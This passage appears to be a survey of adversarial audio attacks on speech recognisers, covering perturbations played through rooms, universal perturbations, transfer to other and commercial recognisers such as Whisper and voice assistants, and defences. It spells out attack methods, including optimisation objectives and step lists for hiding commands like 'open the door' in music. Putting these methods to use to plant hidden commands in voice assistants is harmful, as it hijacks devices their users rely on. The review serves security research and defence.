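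This time the group ran a listening test. Sixty-one Mechanical Turk workers listened by phone to a recorded conversation of about a minute, with some parts altered, and wrote down what they heard. They were right 98% of the time for the unaltered parts and 90% for the altered ones. The group reports no significant difference because the p-value of 0.024 was above the threshold they had set, 0.01. The difference would be significant at the more common threshold of 0.05. The altered speech was probably a little harder to understand. A dissident might accept that, but it doesn't support the claim that the changes "create no obstacle" for listeners.

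The attack was less effective in later tests. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) tried it on seven newer recognisers with clean audiobook recordings. Deleting parts that held less than 1% of the recording's power hardly raised the word error rate, and deleting more caused damage that people could easily hear. They noticed that the original study's published samples were of lower quality than the audiobooks, and suggested that the attack may work best on speech that is already difficult to recognise. In *DistriBlock* (2023), a study of detecting adversarial audio, only the strongest of three settings posed "a genuine threat". Phone calls are poorer recordings than audiobooks, so the attack may still help the dissident, but recognisers seem to depend less on the weak parts of clear speech than the 2019 results implied.

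## Playback in a room, reuse on other recordings and transfer to other recognisers

Carlini and Wagner could make DeepSpeech output any phrase, but each perturbation worked on only one recording and one recogniser, and only when the audio file was fed in directly. Researchers have since made such perturbations work when played aloud at short range, and have found single perturbations that garble the transcript of almost any recording. Getting a second recogniser to output the chosen phrase has proved much harder, although some newer recognisers are more vulnerable to this.

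### How a room changes a sound

When a loudspeaker plays a sharp click, a microphone across the room records the click and then a trail of weaker copies that have bounced off the walls, floor and furniture. Engineers call this recording an impulse response. It captures what the room does to any sound that travels between those two positions, because each sample of a digital recording acts like a click of a certain height. If h(k) is the strength of the reflection that arrives k samples late, the microphone records

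y(n) = Σ (over delays k) h(k) · x(n − k)

For example, suppose the direct sound arrives at full strength and one reflection follows two samples later at half strength. A file with the samples 4, 2, 0, −2 then becomes 4, 2, 2, −1, 0, −1.

Echoes carry sound from one frame into later ones, about 30 if the echo lasts a third of a second. They also change the balance of frequencies. An echo that arrives 5 milliseconds late at 40% of the original amplitude raises a 200 Hz tone to 1.4 times its amplitude, because the peaks coincide, and lowers a 300 Hz tone to 0.6 times, because peaks meet troughs. Moving the microphone changes the delay, and therefore which frequencies the echo strengthens or weakens.

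A perturbation computed for one position can depend on that position's pattern of echoes. To prevent this, the attacker can use expectation over transformations with random room impulse responses instead of noise, so that the optimisation keeps a change to the sound only if it helps in most rooms. Applying an impulse response takes only multiplication and addition, so the gradient passes through it easily. Qin's group used this approach with simulated rooms but tested the perturbations only in software.

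### Playing altered music to DeepSpeech

For *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma collected 615 impulse responses that other researchers had recorded, mostly to study how to remove echo from speech. Their search solves

minimise E[loss(h ∗ (x + F(v)) + w, target) + ε‖v‖]

Here x is the music, v is the perturbation and h is a randomly chosen impulse response. The star applies h to the sound, as in the previous formula. F is a filter that keeps only frequencies between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, so that the attack does not rely on sounds that a loudspeaker or microphone would cut. The random noise w represents noise from the recording equipment.

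The pair used two four-second clips, one from a Bach cello suite and one from a song by Owl City, which Carlini and Wagner and the CommanderSong group had already attacked. A portable loudspeaker played the altered clips in a meeting room, and a microphone half a metre away recorded them for DeepSpeech. The pair also broadcast the clips to a portable radio in the same room. They played each version ten times through the loudspeaker and ten times by radio, and counted only exact transcripts as successes. The table gives the highest signal-to-noise ratio, and so the quietest perturbation, that reached each success rate by both methods.

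| Music | Phrase | Ratio for 100% success | Ratio for at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | "hello world" | 9.3 dB | 11.9 dB |
| Bach | "open the door" | 5.3 dB | 6.6 dB |
| Bach | "ok google" | 0.2 dB | 4.2 dB |
| Owl City | "hello world" | 11.8 dB | 12.2 dB |
| Owl City | "open the door" | 13.4 dB | 14.6 dB |
| Owl City | "ok google" | 2.6 dB | 8.7 dB |

At 13.4 decibels the perturbation has about 5% of the music's power, or a fifth of its amplitude. At 0.2 decibels it is almost as strong as the music. Phrase length does not explain the difference, since "ok google" has the fewest letters and was the hardest to produce. The song with a singer always needed less added sound than the cello, which agrees with Yuan and colleagues' finding that parts of a song help to form the command. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the numbers are clear.)

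Yakura and Sakuma note that CommanderSong's playback versions all had signal-to-noise ratios below 2 decibels. The comparison slightly favours their attack, because CommanderSong's commands were much longer, at up to 12 words, and its microphone was three times as far away.

The perfect scores also involve some luck. For each combination of music and phrase, the researchers played 500 intermediate versions of the sound, which took more than 18 hours, and reported the quietest version that never failed. A version that works nine times out of ten has a 12% chance of succeeding in all 20 plays, so when many versions are tested, some will score higher than their true success rate. The paper does not report playing the selected versions again.

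The most informative test removed parts of the method. The search still found a working perturbation for "hello world" without the impulse responses, provided it kept the filter and the noise, but the ratio fell to −4.2 decibels for Bach and −3.8 for Owl City, meaning the perturbation was more than twice as powerful as the music. Including the impulse responses cut its power by a factor of about 22 for Bach and 36 for Owl City. An attacker can therefore succeed in a room without modelling echo, but only with a much louder perturbation. No other reduced version of the method worked.

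The pair then asked 25 people on Mechanical Turk about each of the six clips with a perfect score. Between 32% and 56% noticed something abnormal, with comments such as "the music seemed a bit fuzzy", and nobody heard the target phrase. When participants saw a list of eight phrases that included the right one, most said they could not tell, and only 46 of the 150 answers named a phrase. Six of those 46 were correct, or 13%, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing. Lepori and Firestone found that people did much better than chance with the Sphinx commands, so these musical commands seem to be better hidden. However, this test is less sensitive than theirs, because people who had half heard something could still answer that they were not sure.

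### Longer distances and other rooms

Half a metre is not far. In *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks and defences, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues listed the weaknesses of attacks that disguise a command in clean-sounding audio and play it through a loudspeaker. The attacker had to know the recogniser's parameters and have access to the victim's equipment, the range was short, background noise could spoil the attack, and preparing one sound could take hours. (The survey gives 18 hours for Yakura and Sakuma, but those were the hours of playback and not of computation.)

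The range has since grown. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, which also draws random impulse responses during the search, cites a later attack that worked at up to 6 metres, even without a line of sight between loudspeaker and microphone. By the survey's figures, an average American room measures 11 by 16 feet, or just under 6 metres from corner to corner, so an attack with that range could be played from anywhere in the room.

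Hiding the perturbation remains difficult after it has passed through a room. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) studies this problem in attacks on programs that clean up noisy speech. The perturbation must fall below the masking thresholds at the listener's position after the room has altered it. The attacker could work backwards from an inaudible sound if the room's effect could be reversed exactly, but a room may almost cancel some frequencies, which no filter can then restore. The researchers therefore reverse the effect approximately and correct the remaining error by gradient descent. They tested this only in simulated rooms.

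### One perturbation for many recordings

An attacker who wants to disrupt a live conversation cannot spend an hour on each sentence. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, looked for a single perturbation that would make DeepSpeech fail on almost anything a person might say. They adapted an existing method for images:

1. Start with a silent perturbation.
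2. Add it to a training recording. If at least half the characters in DeepSpeech's transcript change, go on to the next recording.
3. Otherwise, search for the smallest extra change that achieves this. Carlini and Wagner lowered the CTC loss for a target phrase. Here the search raises the loss for the original transcript, so any wrong text will do.
4. Add the extra change to the perturbation and cut off whatever exceeds a fixed limit.
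5. Repeat until the perturbation works on a large enough share of recordings outside the training set.

The same perturbation has to work on every recording, so later corrections in training tend to undo changes that help with only one voice or sentence. The group trained a perturbation about nine seconds long on 5,000 recordings from Common Voice, then added it to recordings outside that set. They also tested it on a second recogniser, based on WaveNet, which they had not used in training.

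| Limit per sample | Relative distortion | DeepSpeech fooled | DeepSpeech character error rate | WaveNet recogniser fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −42 dB | 56% | 64% | – |
| 150 | −38 dB | 72% | 82% | 27% |
| 200 | −36 dB | 80% | 95% | 31% |
| 300 | −32 dB | 89% | 111% | 42% |
| 400 | −30 dB | 88% | 107% | 63% |

"Fooled" means that the transcript changed by more than half its length from the transcript of the unaltered recording. This fairly strict criterion excludes mere misspellings.

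Random noise with the same limit caused far fewer failures in DeepSpeech. The group does not report this comparison for the WaveNet recogniser, so part of the 63% may come from ordinary sensitivity to noise.

With distortion of around −31 decibels, an attacker who knew the recording could force DeepSpeech to output any sentence. At about the same level, without knowing the recording, Neekhara's group could make nine out of ten transcripts wrong but could not choose the words in them. Choosing the words is much harder without the recording because the attacker has to cancel every sound the speaker makes and supply every letter of the target phrase.

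According to *DUAP* (2026), Zong and colleagues have since developed universal perturbations that force specific transcriptions. It also reports that other researchers have computed untargeted universal perturbations on several local recognisers at once so that they also work on unknown systems. *DUAP* itself tries to fool a speech recogniser and a speaker-identification system with the same sound.

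Neekhara and colleagues added their perturbation directly to the audio files, starting at the first sample of every recording. Somebody trying to disrupt a conversation would have to play the sound in a room, without knowing when the recording begins. Computing the perturbation for random starting points and room impulse responses might solve both problems, but would probably require more noise.

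### Nine copies of DeepSpeech

Companies keep the parameters of most commercial recognisers secret, so the value of a white-box attack depends on whether audio made to fool one recogniser also fools another. For *SoK*, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues tested this under conditions that strongly favoured the attacker. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech on the same recordings with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the parameters.

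They then used Carlini and Wagner's attack on 98 recordings that all the copies transcribed correctly, with 11 target phrases such as "open the door". This produced 17,243 altered recordings, some that barely succeeded and others with a much louder perturbation. None made another copy output the target phrase or even include it among its ten most probable transcripts.

Giving the copies the same random seed made no difference. The group also tried projected gradient descent, an attack that keeps making the target more probable even after it succeeds. This produced almost 240,000 further recordings, none of which transferred either.

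Two copies trained with the same seed and data ought to be identical. The group attributes the difference to the graphics cards used for training, which do not carry out every calculation the same way each time. For instance, they may add numbers in a different order and so round them differently. Over days of training, such tiny differences can produce recognisers that perform equally well but respond differently to a carefully tuned perturbation.

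This explains how the copies came to differ, but not why the difference matters so much, since separately trained image classifiers also differ and attacks often transfer between them. The results for easier targets are more informative. The group used as the target the text that DeepSpeech considered second most likely, which might be "Mary belittled a lamb" for a recording of "Mary had a little lamb". This time 6.5% of the quieter perturbations and 40% of the louder ones worked on another copy. With the third most likely text, the rates fell to 3% and 31%. Transfer is therefore possible when the phrase is close to what the speaker said and the perturbation is well above the minimum needed, whereas an attacker generally wants a very different phrase and a quiet perturbation.

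### Why a chosen phrase seldom transfers

Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, looked for the parts of a recogniser that prevent transfer. They began with DeepSpeech, but the transfer rate stayed at zero whatever they removed, so they built a much smaller recogniser for recordings of a single spoken digit, from one to nine. It computed MFCCs, passed them through a recurrent layer and output a character for each frame. They trained five copies and measured how often a perturbation that changed one copy's output, for example from "one" to "seven", had the same effect on the others. Then they changed one feature of the recogniser at a time and repeated the experiment.

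| Version of the recogniser | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| Original | 42% |
| Trained on pictures of digits instead of speech | 19% |
| Layers that learn their own features instead of MFCCs | 60% |
| Convolutional layer instead of the recurrent one | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording instead of a sequence | 99% |
| Vocabulary of 30 words instead of nine | 19% |
| Four digits in a row instead of one | 4% |

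Longer phrases transfer less often, roughly as expected if each digit transfers independently. With a probability of 0.42 per digit, all four digits would transfer in 0.42⁴, or about 3%, of cases, close to the measured 4%. At the same rate per word, a 15-word sentence would transfer about twice in a million attempts, even between these very simple recognisers.

Abdullah and colleagues concluded that real recognisers would remain safe from targeted transfer, because the features that prevent it also make recognisers accurate. This argument is convincing for large vocabularies and long sentences, which every general recogniser has to handle, but less convincing for MFCCs and recurrent layers, which many newer systems no longer use.

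### Commercial assistants

Some attacks on commercial products had worked nevertheless. CommanderSong's perturbations for Kaldi made two iFLYTEK products output short commands. *SoK* suggests that iFLYTEK may have used a modified version of the same pretrained Kaldi model, so the two systems may still have had much in common. One reason given for this guess is an earlier iFLYTEK system, but the products themselves could not be inspected.

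*Devil's Whisper*, the later attack by some of the same researchers, used a small local model that imitated a commercial system instead of depending on such a coincidence. Chen and colleagues trained this substitute on the commercial system's responses to recordings. They then computed perturbations on it together with a larger open-source recogniser, so that a sound had to work on both. According to the survey's overview, the attack took about 1,500 queries and 4.6 hours, and its range through a loudspeaker was 5 to 200 centimetres.

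This is compatible with the failure of 17,243 recordings to transfer between copies of DeepSpeech. Those copies were trained on the same data, but none was trained to reproduce another's errors, whereas a substitute is trained on the target's own outputs. The attackers could also test candidates on the real system and keep those that worked. They hid short commands in music at levels that would be conspicuous in speech. An attacker on a commercial assistant also needs only one working recording, whereas the transfer studies count how many of the altered recordings work.

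Commercial systems are easier targets when the attacker only wants the transcript to fail. *Attacks as Defenses* (2022), by Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, describes an attack called Yeehaw Junction that needs no gradients. It deletes parts of the signal, as the group's earlier Kenansville attack did, but also clips the sound and adds noise, so that the recogniser outputs nothing. The group tuned recordings on one of four commercial services and played them to the others. On average, 74% also worked on another service. The rate ranged from 31% for recordings tuned on IBM and played to Azure to 97% for those tuned on Azure or Wit.ai and played to IBM.

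The intended use is an audio CAPTCHA that people can understand and recognisers can't, unlike the puzzles that Google's recogniser solved in 2016.

### Recognisers that learn from unlabelled speech

From 2020 onwards, many new recognisers first learned from thousands of hours of speech without transcripts. During this self-supervised pretraining, the system learns to predict hidden parts of a recording from the rest. Engineers then train it on a smaller amount of transcribed speech, usually with the CTC loss. Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT are well-known examples. They take the raw waveform as input rather than MFCCs and have no recurrent layers.

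Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, found that attacks aimed at a phrase of the attacker's choice do transfer between these systems. They altered 85 audiobook sentences so that each would be transcribed as a different sentence of similar length, at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 30 decibels. The search added up the losses of a large Wav2Vec2 model and a large HuBERT model, and used a third model, Data2Vec, to decide which version of the perturbation to keep. It also switched off random parts of the first two networks so that the perturbation could not depend on every detail of them. In a separate test without this random switching, the attack succeeded faster on the known model but lost its effect on others.

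The researchers then tested the recordings on 12 further models.

| Tested models | Pretraining | Words of the target phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Six models | Self-supervised, on the same or similar audiobooks | 50% to 81% |
| Two models | Self-supervised, on other speech | about 20% |
| Four models | None of this kind | 6% to 8% |

The percentages are one minus the word error rate against the target, so 50% means about half the target phrase was transcribed correctly. Few of these transcripts would meet Carlini and Wagner's exact-match rule, but the attacks did far better than those with DeepSpeech, which failed completely. All eight self-supervised models also failed to transcribe the original sentence, with a word error rate of at least 100% against it.

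These 12 models differ in many ways, so the group ran a second experiment to isolate the cause. They trained Wav2Vec2 networks on transcribed speech alone, without the self-supervised stage. Perturbations transferred between these networks and the pretrained models had practically no effect in either direction. The networks without pretraining made more mistakes, which could have distorted the comparison. But pretrained models trained on only one or ten hours of transcribed speech were about as inaccurate or worse, and they remained vulnerable.

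Olivier and colleagues attribute this to overlap in the features that models learn. Speech is so redundant that people can follow it even when most frequencies are missing, so two equally good recognisers trained only to transcribe can rely on different features. Models trained to predict hidden parts of a recording need a fuller description of the sound, so they share more features even when trained separately. To make a model output a long phrase, an attacker must change many features at once, and the attack transfers only if each of them also matters to the second model.

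They tested part of this reasoning. They tried only to insert the word "But" at the start of the correct transcript, using five small recognisers trained from scratch, and this transferred in 18% of cases. They also tried to dictate the order of an image classifier's top several labels, rather than only the most probable one. Transfer fell from above 30% to near chance as the list grew, although the attack still worked on the original model. Both results support the view that precise targets are hard to transfer. Neither experiment measured how many features two speech models share, which the group considered too difficult to test directly.

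### Whisper and other current recognisers

*Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) confirms the pattern and shows its limits. Perturbations transfer well in both directions between Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, but not to the small version of Whisper. Whisper takes the logarithms of energy in mel bands as input, like Google's 2015 network, and writes pieces of words one after another. Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT instead assign a letter to each frame, and a perturbation designed to change one of those letters has no direct equivalent in Whisper.

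The study does not show that Whisper resists attacks in general, because it left white-box attacks on Whisper to future research. Other researchers have attacked Whisper directly. The short segment from *Muting Whisper* makes it return empty transcripts, and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, examines how robust such attacks are and whether they can be made harder to hear. An empty transcript still seems to be an easy target, as it was with DeepSpeech in 2018, although the mechanism in Whisper is different.

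Another 2026 study, *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, does report transfer to Whisper. The attack converts a recording into the features of a self-supervised model, changes those features and turns them back into sound with a vocoder, here a neural network that generates a waveform. It works on several versions of Whisper and on CTC recognisers. The idea resembles Iter, Huang and Jermann's noisy 2017 attack on MFCCs, but a modern vocoder can generate natural speech. In the new study, the output was similar to the original according to both listeners and automatic measures. The researchers acknowledge that they need larger listening tests and have not examined a broad range of commercial services or recognisers that transcribe speech as it arrives.

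Newer attacks still have the older restrictions. In the 2025 study of speech denoisers, perturbations hidden under the hearing threshold made four current models produce unintelligible output, but each perturbation worked on only one model and one recording, and the attacker needed the model's gradients.

### Defences when the attacker adapts

Attacks are hard to transfer between recognisers, which helps defend systems with secret parameters. Purpose-built defences have a weaker record. *SoK* distinguishes attackers who know nothing of a defence from those who know exactly how it works and adjust their attack. Most of the defences it lists had no reported test against informed attackers.

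Adversarial training, a commonly proposed defence, adds attacked recordings with their correct transcripts to the training data. The survey advises against it for speech because it can make a recogniser less accurate on ordinary recordings and cannot stop the hidden commands of 2019, which produce nearly the same features as real speech. A recogniser that learned to reject those features would reject real commands too. Olivier and colleagues, who include one of the survey's researchers, nevertheless recommend adapting adversarial training to speech. They are concerned with small perturbations, which do change the features, so the objection about hidden commands doesn't apply. They agree that existing defences reduce accuracy.

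A device listening in a room can try to detect whether a sound comes from a person or a loudspeaker. Some detectors work only at very short distances (6 centimetres in one case), and many use a trained classifier, which an attacker can target along with the recogniser. The survey highlights a detector by Blue and colleagues that worked at up to 5 metres and still worked against an attacker who knew about it. It protects against any attack that needs a loudspeaker, whatever the sound, but cannot protect a service that receives files or phone calls.

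Shen suggests protecting Whisper with a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies before transcription, much like the audio squeezing proposed against CommanderSong. An attacker who knows about the filter can restrict the search to the frequencies that remain. Yakura and Sakuma's perturbations contained nothing above 4,000 Hz and still worked through a loudspeaker. The defender cannot set the limit much lower without removing speech frequencies that the recogniser needs. The filter may still be useful if it forces the attacker to add more audible noise, as Eisenhofer and colleagues' filter for Kaldi did.
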